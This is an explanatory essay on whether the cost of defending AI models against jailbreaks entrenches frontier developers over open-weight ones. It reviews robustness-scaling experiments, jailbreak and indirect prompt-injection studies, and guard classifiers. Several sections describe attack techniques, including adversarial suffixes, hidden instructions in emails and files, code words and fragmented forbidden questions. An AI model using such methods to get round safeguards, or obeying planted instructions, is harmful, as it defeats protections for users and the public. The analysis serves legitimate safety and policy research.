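# Does the Cost of Defending AI Models Entrench Frontier Developers over Open-Weight Models?

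## The argument and its premises

Companies that develop AI models spend money on safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping to make a weapon, for example, even when a user tries to trick it. According to one argument in the economics of AI, this spending ends up protecting the largest companies from competition. The premises are that strong safeguards need large models and costly training, and that a model anyone can download will not keep its safeguards for long. If governments or customers then insist on strong safeguards, only the few firms that already lead the field and keep their models on their own servers can supply them.

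The argument is also used as an accusation. Masnick (2026), in *ai safety*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, charged the AI company Anthropic with opposing a ban on downloadable models while favouring rules that would remove whatever makes them good. The economics need to be tested separately from anyone's motives, because a company can be protected by a rule it never asked for or lobby for one that doesn't help it.

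### Basic terms

Much of the argument depends on who holds a model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that developers adjust during training and that encode most of what the model has learned. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stay with the developer, and users reach the model only through the developer's or a partner's servers. Open-weight does not mean open-source, as computer scientist James Landay stresses in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, trains models at or near the highest current capability.

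The remaining technical and cost terms are these, with invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How well a model or its safeguards hold up against inputs designed to make them fail | A spam filter still catches an email after the sender adds a string of odd characters to it |
| Jailbreak | A prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent | A user asks for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel, and the model supplies it |
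| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across most questions in a domain | One opening text unlocks nearly every question about nerve agents |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that make the model fail | A model refuses 200 harmful questions, then answers 50 of them once an attacker rewords them: 25% |
| Adversarial training | Training a model on attacks that succeeded against it, so that it learns to resist them | Engineers train the model to refuse those 50 reworded questions |
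| Guard model | A separate, usually smaller model that screens another model's inputs and outputs | A small classifier reads every prompt to a chatbot and blocks those about bomb-making |
| Linear probe | A very cheap classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text | A weighted sum of activations flags a conversation as probably about explosives |
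| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a small dataset, which can add skills or remove safeguards | A hospital trains a downloaded model on its own discharge letters |
| Tamper resistance | How much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights one holds | A safeguard that disappears after an hour of fine-tuning has very little |
| Fixed cost | A cost that is the same however much a firm sells | The bill for adversarial training |
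| Marginal cost | A cost that grows with each unit sold | The computing that a guard model uses on each prompt |

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) calculates the attack success rate using only the cases that a model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, an incapable model's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks, and small models would look less robust than they are.

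### The five premises

To get from the cost of safeguards to a lasting advantage for the leading closed developers, the argument needs all of the following.

1. Larger models gain more from adversarial training than smaller models do.
2. Strong defence is expensive, and cheap defences do not match it.
3. Released weights cannot keep their safeguards.
4. Law or buyers make robustness a condition of selling.
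5. The resulting burden falls harder on open-weight developers than on frontier developers.

The premise about larger models draws on experiments in which Howe and colleagues attacked and retrained models of many sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round requires more of it. Where a large model started out more robust than a small one, training preserved its advantage without widening it. The claim that larger models "gain more" is therefore true per round of training but false per unit of computation, and the premise should be stated in terms of one or the other. If larger models have no useful advantage, a small firm can defend a small model about as well as a large firm can defend a large one, and model size no longer supports the argument.

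Premise 2 requires both that the strongest defences are expensive and that cheap ones are inadequate. An expensive defence does not harm competition if a cheap one satisfies the regulator or the customer. If a guard model or a linear probe stopped nearly as many attacks as the most expensive defences, at a small fraction of the main model's running cost, any developer with a server could afford adequate protection, and the cost of safety would no longer favour large firms over small ones.

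Premise 3 concerns what happens after release. A developer that runs its own servers can screen prompts, fix a weakness quickly or cut off an abusive customer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the refusals away or choose not to run the guard model. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), even the companies that signed a July 2026 statement in support of open weights accepted that released weights are beyond the original developer's control. If open-weight developers could make safeguards highly tamper-resistant, they could build them in before release and compete on the same terms as everyone else. They would still have to pay for the safeguards, as a small closed developer would.

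If premise 4 is false and nobody requires robustness, frontier developers are at a disadvantage, because they spend heavily on it and their careless rivals don't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. They described most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements. As of February 2026, then, the premise described a trend more than a general condition of the market. Buyers can also require robustness without any law, for instance if a bank refuses to deploy a chatbot that fails its security tests.

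Premise 5 is a comparison, and it can fail even if the other four hold. Its main support is the industry's cost structure. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in 2024 that AI models resemble books and television shows in that the first copy takes vast resources and further copies cost little. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* warned that such markets tend towards a few dominant companies. Safeguards with large fixed costs add to that tendency. A safeguard that costs $50 million to develop costs 50 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers, and $50 per customer for a company with one million. An open-weight developer may also earn nothing from people who run downloaded copies.

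Yet the burden may fall on someone other than the open-weight developer. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American in July 2026 that he expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once Moonshot had released the weights. Such a host can run a guard model on its own servers and spread the cost over all its customers, whichever models they use, so the open-weight developer would pay none of it. Lawmakers could also write a rule that applied only to the biggest companies, which would burden frontier developers first.

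### Model size and control of deployment

The phrase "large closed developer" combines two properties that need not go together: the size of the model and control over its deployment, meaning who runs the model and who can change or withdraw it after launch.

Kimi K3 is very large, and its developer, Moonshot AI, has given up exclusive control of it. The launch post on Kimi's website puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters and describes it as the first open model of that size. It uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, at a time, so each word takes much less computing than the total suggests. The same post places its overall performance behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models that Moonshot tested. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights on 27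 July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), so running the model takes a great deal of hardware.

The opposite case would be a start-up that trains a three-billion-parameter model to answer tax questions and offers it only through its own server. K3 is more than 900 times as large, but the start-up could screen every prompt, read its logs and replace the model by the next day. Moonshot can do none of this to a copy of K3 running in someone else's data centre.

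The premises affect these two companies differently. If larger models are easier to defend, Moonshot benefits and the start-up suffers. If strong defence carries a high fixed cost, the start-up has few customers over whom to spread it. If released weights cannot keep their safeguards, only Moonshot has a problem. The premises therefore form two separate arguments. The argument from cost applies to small developers whether or not they release their weights, while the argument from control applies to open release by developers of any size. Evidence for one does not support the other, so an experiment showing that scale helps defence is not evidence against K3, nor is one showing that fine-tuning strips out safeguards evidence against the start-up.

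K3 allows the comparison with size held constant. Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July, according to Scientific American, and for ten days it was a closed model that customers could reach only through the company's own services. On 27 July the same weights became public. The model's size and training had not changed, and Moonshot lost only the ability to control every copy. It still controls its own service, which continues alongside the downloads, so the same model can be well guarded there and unguarded elsewhere.

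A developer's control over a hosted model also has a drawback for users. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used AI models to simulate answers to a Korean media survey, comparing Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is available only through a server, with an open-weight model from LG AI Research. The study notes that researchers can keep an open model unchanged and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted model can drift as its provider changes it. Being able to change a model after release lets a closed developer repair a safeguard, but it also makes a researcher's results hard to reproduce.

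Frontier developers and open-weight developers also overlap. OpenAI and Google both offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems on their own servers. If a rule made open release impractical, these companies would lose a product line, whereas a developer whose whole strategy rests on open release would have to change its business. That developer might still survive by keeping its next model closed, so the rule would shut out a way of distributing models but not necessarily the firm.

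### A lead, a barrier to entry and entrenchment

If the premises hold and the leading closed developers do gain an advantage, how serious it is depends on what kind it is. The mildest kind is a temporary lead, where a company has the safest product this year and competitors may match it next year. Competition regularly produces such leads, and explaining them doesn't require a theory of market power.

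A barrier to entry is a cost or condition that makes it harder for new firms to compete with established ones, but economists have never agreed on which costs count. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to two definitions. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier broadly as any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms, and he included economies of scale and large capital requirements. George Stigler objected in 1968 that a barrier must be a cost that newcomers bear and established firms do not. Under his definition, a large entry cost is not a barrier if incumbents also had to pay it and everyone has access to the same technology.

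Whether a safety rule counts as a barrier to entry can depend on the definition used. Schmalensee (2004) shows how with a small model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where Q is the quantity that buyers take at price P. Producing another unit costs nothing, and firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Each newcomer must first pay a sunk entry cost F, which it cannot recover by leaving. With one incumbent and N newcomers, every firm earns 1/(N+2)² before the entry cost, so N newcomers can enter profitably only if F is below that figure. For a single newcomer, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.11.

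Now suppose entry costs 0.10, and a new safety rule raises that cost to 0.12 for every firm, including the incumbent. Without the rule, one rival would have entered and the price would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. With it, no rival enters, and the incumbent, which earns 0.25 before its own costs, keeps the market. Stigler would see no barrier to entry here because both firms face the same cost, but Bain would see one. Bain's definition is more useful for the question of entrenchment because the rule kept a competitor out even though it treated every firm alike. Schmalensee also prefers Bain's definition for US antitrust cases, where the practical issue is whether new firms could undo a loss of competition.

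The result depends on the cost being sunk. Adversarial training is a sunk cost, since a developer can't recover what it spent on computing if the product fails. The running cost of a guard model is much less clearly a sunk cost, because it ends when the firm stops serving customers. An expensive guard model raises prices, but it does not put a newcomer's capital at risk in the same way. McAfee and Mialon add that sunk costs and uncertainty reinforce each other, since a firm that is unsure of the market gains by waiting before it commits money it cannot get back. A developer that does not know what next year's safety rules will require has the same reason to wait.

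Neither definition specifies how long a barrier has to last. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, regards this as the concept's main failing, arguing that what matters in practice is how many years new firms take to bring down a high price, and that a long run that never arrives is of little interest. Entrenchment, by contrast, means a lasting market advantage for established firms that rivals cannot compete away. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a similar idea when it decides whether to place a large digital company under special rules. Under the CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024), market power is entrenched if it is more than transient, and officials must look at least five years ahead and ask where the power came from and whether its sources are likely to remain.

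Suppose a firm leads only because it spent $200 million on adversarial training while its rivals spent $20 million each. The methods are public, and anyone can rent the chips. Under Stigler's definition, this lead is not a barrier to entry, because a rival can spend the same amount. Carlton gives the example of an incumbent that spent a million dollars on its reputation and has no reason to expect excess profits so long as a newcomer can do the same. Whether Bain would find a barrier depends on the size of the market, particularly whether a second firm could spend $200 million and earn it back.

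Entrenchment is harder to establish for a firm that has to train each new model against attacks, because it pays for that training again with every model, at the same time as its challengers. Its advantage lasts only as long as it can outspend everyone else.

The conclusion changes if the spending yields something that rivals cannot buy, and records of real attacks are a plausible example. Academics quoted by the NTIA observe that open-weight developers generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers collect. A company that sees thousands of attempted jailbreaks every day on its own servers can train against them, while a developer receives no such data from copies running on other people's machines. Even Stigler would recognise this as a difference in cost, and it could persist from one model to the next. But the advantage comes from running the service rather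 than from the size of the model, so the tax start-up also collects logs, though fewer, and Moonshot collects them from customers who use K3 on its servers.

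## Whether larger models are easier to defend

The main evidence on whether larger models gain more from adversarial training comes from experiments that Howe and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. "Easier to defend" can mean that a large model resists attacks without special training, learns to resist them from fewer examples, or costs less to protect. The experiments produced a different result for each meaning.

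### The experiments

Howe and colleagues ran most of their tests on Pythia, a family of research models that share one design and were trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They repeated many of the tests on Qwen2.5, a more capable family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters but adversarially trained only those with up to 7 billion.

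In six of the seven tasks, the model chose between two answers. It decided whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations showed the more helpful assistant, which showed the more harmless one, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. Even tiny models can do most of these tasks, and it is easy to tell whether an attack worked, because a successful attack switches the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

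The seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful questions that a chat model should refuse. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the chat model had answered them. Small models were poor subjects for this test. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of the questions before any attack.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until something works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's weights, starts with ten arbitrary tokens, calculates which replacements would push the model towards the wrong answer, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST doesn't need the weights. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

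Adversarial training began with a model that could already do its task and an empty pool of attacks. Each round then went as follows.

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model as the target.
2. Add the attacked examples to the pool.
3. Draw 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 come from the pool and the rest from ordinary data. Favour attacks that are recent or successful.
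4. Train the model on those 1,000 examples and save a copy for later testing.

The attacks became stronger during training, with GCG rising from 8 search steps to 64. The largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, which kept total computation roughly comparable across sizes.

### Size without adversarial training

Size alone did not reliably protect models. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20% of them. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

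Only on the harmful questions was there a steady trend, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. These were the only models in the study that their developer had safety-trained, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones learned more from that training. If so, size helped by making training more effective, which is close to the premise.

### Fewer rounds but more computation

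Adversarial training made models of every size more resistant to attack. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round took so much more computation that the total was still higher. In each round, the developer searches for attacks and trains the model on them, and both steps take more computation for a larger model. For example, a model with ten times as many parameters that needs half as many rounds still uses five times as much computation. A developer who wants a spam filter that withstands a particular attack can therefore get one with less computation by starting with a small model. This counts against the argument that the cost of defense entrenches frontier developers.

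Besides computation, a company may also pay people to write attacks, which Howe and colleagues generated automatically. If each attack cost $50 and each round needed 200 new ones, for example, ten rounds would cost $100,000 and five would cost $50,000. A large model's ability to learn from fewer examples therefore saves a significant amount when human attackers are the main expense. A robust small model is also no substitute for a large one if customers want a system that can write software all day and the small model isn't capable enough to do that.

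Adversarial training also took little computation compared with pretraining, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities. In one test on spam, an attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, that training comes to about 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about nine minutes.

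An expense of that size keeps nobody out of a market. Protecting a spam filter from one kind of attack is far easier than blocking every way of getting a weapon recipe from a chatbot, and a chatbot developer will need many times more training. But even a thousand times as much would cost only 1% as much as pretraining, so pretraining would still be the bigger obstacle for a newcomer planning to train a large model from scratch.

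### Attacks that the model has not seen

Developers rarely know how people will attack a model, so a defence has to work against methods the model was not trained on. Models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and larger models had no advantage. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random tokens and then attacked them with GCG, small models gained more than large ones. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that the large models had already learned whatever they could from such simple attacks.

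Size did help when the attack moved away from the end of the prompt, where all the training attacks had been. When the hostile string came 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, although that test took so much compute that each model had only one run.

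This is the study's best support for the premise, because attackers vary their methods and a defence that survives small variations needs less frequent repair. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an early version of the work, co-author Gleave (2024) gave better generalisation as a reason to choose a larger model even if it isn't much more robust to begin with. But the advantage disappeared once the attack changed more substantially. A large developer then has to find the new attack and retrain, just as a small one does.

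### How attack and defence costs rise together

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate and plotted it against the computation spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The trend for each model is roughly a straight line:

log A = s · log D + b(N)

A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, and N is the size of the model. The slope s is how quickly A rises as D increases, and b(N) sets the height of the line for a model of size N.

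The slopes were below 1 for every model, which favours attackers as long as model size stays the same. With a slope of s = 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's resources (D) multiplies the resources an attacker needs for the same success rate (A) by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Doubling A takes four times the D. If both sides double their resources, the attacker has twice as much as before but needs only 1.41 times as much to reach the same success rate, so the success rate goes up.

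A larger model can have a higher line, which favours the defender. With s = 0.5, the formula becomes A = k√D, where a higher line means a larger k. The units below are arbitrary, and the values of k are invented.

| Model | k | Defence D | Attack A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Smaller | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| Larger | 30 | 400 | 600 |

Attacking the smaller model costs as much as defending it at first, but only half as much once the defender quadruples its budget. With the same defence budget, attacking the larger model costs 50% more than defending it.

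The lines for Pythia did rise with model size. If they keep rising, attacking a large enough model will cost more than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation. Their largest adversarially trained model had 11.6 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 240 times as many. They also did not adversarially train any model that writes answers rather than choosing between two.

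Part of any rise in b(N) also comes simply from larger models taking more compute to run. A model ten times larger takes about ten times as much, for attackers and defenders alike. If it needs as many training rounds and attack steps as the smaller one, both A and D grow tenfold. With s = 0.5, the line then moves up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, even though the model is no harder to fool.

Dividing both amounts by pretraining computation removes this effect for Pythia, because every model in the family was trained on the same amount of text. Larger models were still harder to attack on that measure when adversarial training used the same share of pretraining computation, so part of the advantage of size was real.

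Better methods could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG needs a lot of computation to produce training attacks, and that methods which directly alter a model's internal activations need less. Reducing that computation would help developers of every size.

### What a doubling means in money

A slope compares percentage increases rather than absolute amounts, and a 41% increase in a small cost may be worth less than a 100% increase in a large one. The developer also pays for adversarial training once per model, while attackers pay for each attempt, which is why Howe and colleagues calculated attack costs per prompt.

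Suppose adversarial training costs $10,000, and an attack costs $1 per prompt and works 2% of the time. Each success then costs attackers $50 on average, so they match the developer's spending after 200 successes. If the developer spends another $10,000 and s is 0.5, each success costs about $71. Attackers must then succeed about 480 times before the extra $21 per success adds up to the developer's extra $10,000.

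The value of the extra defence therefore depends on how often people attack the model. A popular chatbot may face enough attacks to justify it, while a small company's tax assistant may not, which reduces the small company's disadvantage. Gleave was less optimistic about defence in 2024. In early results, doubling adversarial training roughly doubled the attacker's cost, which would be a slope near 1, but the defender was already spending orders of magnitude more than the attacker. Gleave also noted that larger models are more valuable to exploit, which may cancel out the extra difficulty of attacking them.

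*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that gives some idea of what attacks cost when people carry them out. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and files that an AI agent would read while working for someone else, an attack called indirect prompt injection. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts, a rate that stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 per success, although participants had more information about each target than real attackers usually do.

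At prices like these, no plausible doubling of defence would deter someone who stands to gain thousands of dollars. Attackers can also share what they find. Howe and colleagues made GCG search for a new string for every prompt, but a universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and others can then reuse it for almost nothing. For the most dangerous uses, where a single success may be too many, whether any attacker can afford the attack matters much more than the total spending on each side.

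### Comparisons of chat models

Researchers have since compared the robustness of many models that write full answers, mostly without adding adversarial training. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open-weight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Some prompts were direct requests, and others used role play, hypothetical stories, false commands or disguised spelling.

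The Spearman correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64. A value of −1 would mean that attacks succeeded less often with each increase in model size, and 0 would mean that the size and attack-success rankings had no consistent relationship. The p-value was 0.12, so if size had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to establish that. Only a correlation stronger than about 0.75, positive or negative, would have met the usual 5% significance threshold. Five of the models also had between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters, so there was little variation in size. The trend they found is in the direction the premise predicts.

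The grading adds more uncertainty, because Microsoft's Phi-4 graded all the answers, including its own, and a preliminary check by a person found far fewer harmful answers. Even so, models of similar size differed widely. Under Phi-4's grading, attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral-7B and 17% of the time against Llama-3-8B.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) covered a much wider range of model sizes. It tested each of 12 models on 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

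| Model | Parameters | Plain request | With jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |
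| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the largest model was far harder to jailbreak than the smallest. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through commercial hosts, which may apply their own filters.

Large models also started with an advantage. The jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18 for every model. Once Pal allowed for grading errors, there was no clear difference in this increase between small and large models. This resembles Howe and colleagues' experiments, where large models kept their initial advantage during training but did not extend it.

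The exceptions matter for a small developer. Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the attack success rate of the slightly smaller Llama 3.2 model, so a start-up with a budget for about three billion parameters could gain a lot by choosing its starting model well. Pal is cautious about Phi's lead, partly because the model ran with different settings, but Phi's rate was still 16%, against 36% for Llama, after Pal subtracted every incoherent reply. At the other end of the size range, DeepSeek-V3 did no better than a Qwen model about a ninth of its size.

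Other comparisons are just as mixed. According to Pal's review of earlier work, *HarmBench* found no effect of size within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and in one set of DeepSeek models GCG worked better against the larger ones. *JailBound* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three families. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an automated method that generally needed more rounds to break larger models but eventually broke all 40 it targeted.

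Developers of closed models often keep their sizes secret, so some researchers compare robustness with general ability instead of size. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, using one model in each pair to try to talk the other into giving harmful answers. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models also made better attackers. A frontier model's advantage against such attacks therefore lasts only until attackers have a model about as capable. Open-weight releases speed this up because attackers can download the models and remove their safeguards, as Panfilov and colleagues did for their tests.

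Ability predicts robustness even less well when models work as agents. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two in their competition, where attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, another highly capable model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in the files and other material that 19 models handled during computing tasks. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, so differences in ability accounted for about 8% of the variation in robustness.

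These comparisons only partly support the premise. Models with about a billion parameters are usually easy to jailbreak, and larger models in the same family are often more resistant. But resistance varies so much among models of similar size that training appears to matter more than size, and a smaller developer can improve its training without building a larger model.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

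Scale might also help after training. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither of which had been adversarially trained for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42, and in another it had to look up a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many such cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

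However, more reasoning did not reliably stop attackers who asked for harmful information. They could often word a request so that it was unclear whether answering broke the rules. Longer reasoning seems to help models apply clear rules, such as ignoring instructions inside a document, more than vague ones. This makes it more useful to businesses protecting their own agents than to governments worried about models giving out information on weapons.

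Smaller models can also benefit from longer reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a token limit or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Like Zaremba and colleagues, they saw little change on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

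Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning makes models less secure when attackers can read the reasoning. A model may mention a secret password while working out that it shouldn't reveal the password. If each token has a probability p of exposing something, the probability of at least one leak in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. If p is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

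One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on its reasoning length rose, in tests that counted hostile content anywhere in the reasoning as a failure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can hide the reasoning from users, whether the weights are open or closed, but not from someone who runs a downloaded copy.

There is some evidence that longer reasoning helps most where a developer has already invested in robustness. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) explicitly instructed models that interpret images to ignore hostile text in a picture. The instruction made attacks much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training but did not help a similar model that had no adversarial training.

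If the same holds for text, a firm that can afford adversarial training gets more from each extra second of reasoning, and its advantage grows. But model size did not explain the results, and McDonald and colleagues got the benefit in a 20-billion-parameter model after lightly fine-tuning the part that processes images.

A more recent paper, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), casts doubt on how much models deliberate about safety. In four open-weight reasoning models, a simple classifier could usually predict from a model's internal activations at the first token of reasoning whether it would refuse. Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts in any test. The changes made a model better at refusing harmful requests or better at accepting harmless ones, but never both.

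The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a smaller share of their reasoning to safety as attacks became more complex, and that attacks succeeded more often as a result. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared several models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning did not help them recognise attacks on other systems.

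Longer reasoning, like running a guard model, is a marginal cost, so it puts less of a newcomer's capital at risk than adversarial training does. Small models also have an advantage here, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use. An 8-billion-parameter model can produce four times as much reasoning as a 32-billion-parameter model with the same computation.

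## What strong defence costs to run

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are the best-documented defence that a company has put into service. In early 2025, they were one of the strongest published defences against jailbreaks and added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model. That supported the premise that strong defence is expensive, but a year later the added cost had fallen to about 1%.

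### The first generation

To train their classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not mustard gas. A version of Claude without safety training then used the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless questions and answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreaks to some of them. They also added harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers would raise fewer false alarms.

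They used this material to fine-tune two classifiers. The input classifier screens the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

A prototype defence did well in red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In an estimated 4,720 hours, 183 active participants found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it unusable as a product.

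An improved version used smaller classifiers, which cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, although that increase, measured on 5,000 conversations, could be due to chance. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

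Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers caught more attacks. The evidence at that point suggested that firms that could afford to run a large classifier on every conversation had an advantage.

### How the cost fell

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. The table compares the results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

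| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier was a response to two kinds of attack. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through a computer program in harmless-looking fragments and told the model to put it back together. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavourings" for chemical ingredients, so that the output classifier would not flag its answers. These tricks can also make a model much less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

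An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes code words easier to spot. With one in place, red-teamers found less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. But a larger model now had to check every answer, so the system cost 50% more to run.

The next step was a cascade, in which a small screening classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger classifier, which decides what to block. The screening classifier can be overcautious because it only triggers a second look. If the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange and the screening classifier a third of that, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Cunningham and colleagues also switched to a newer model and more efficient software. Together with the cascade, these changes made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

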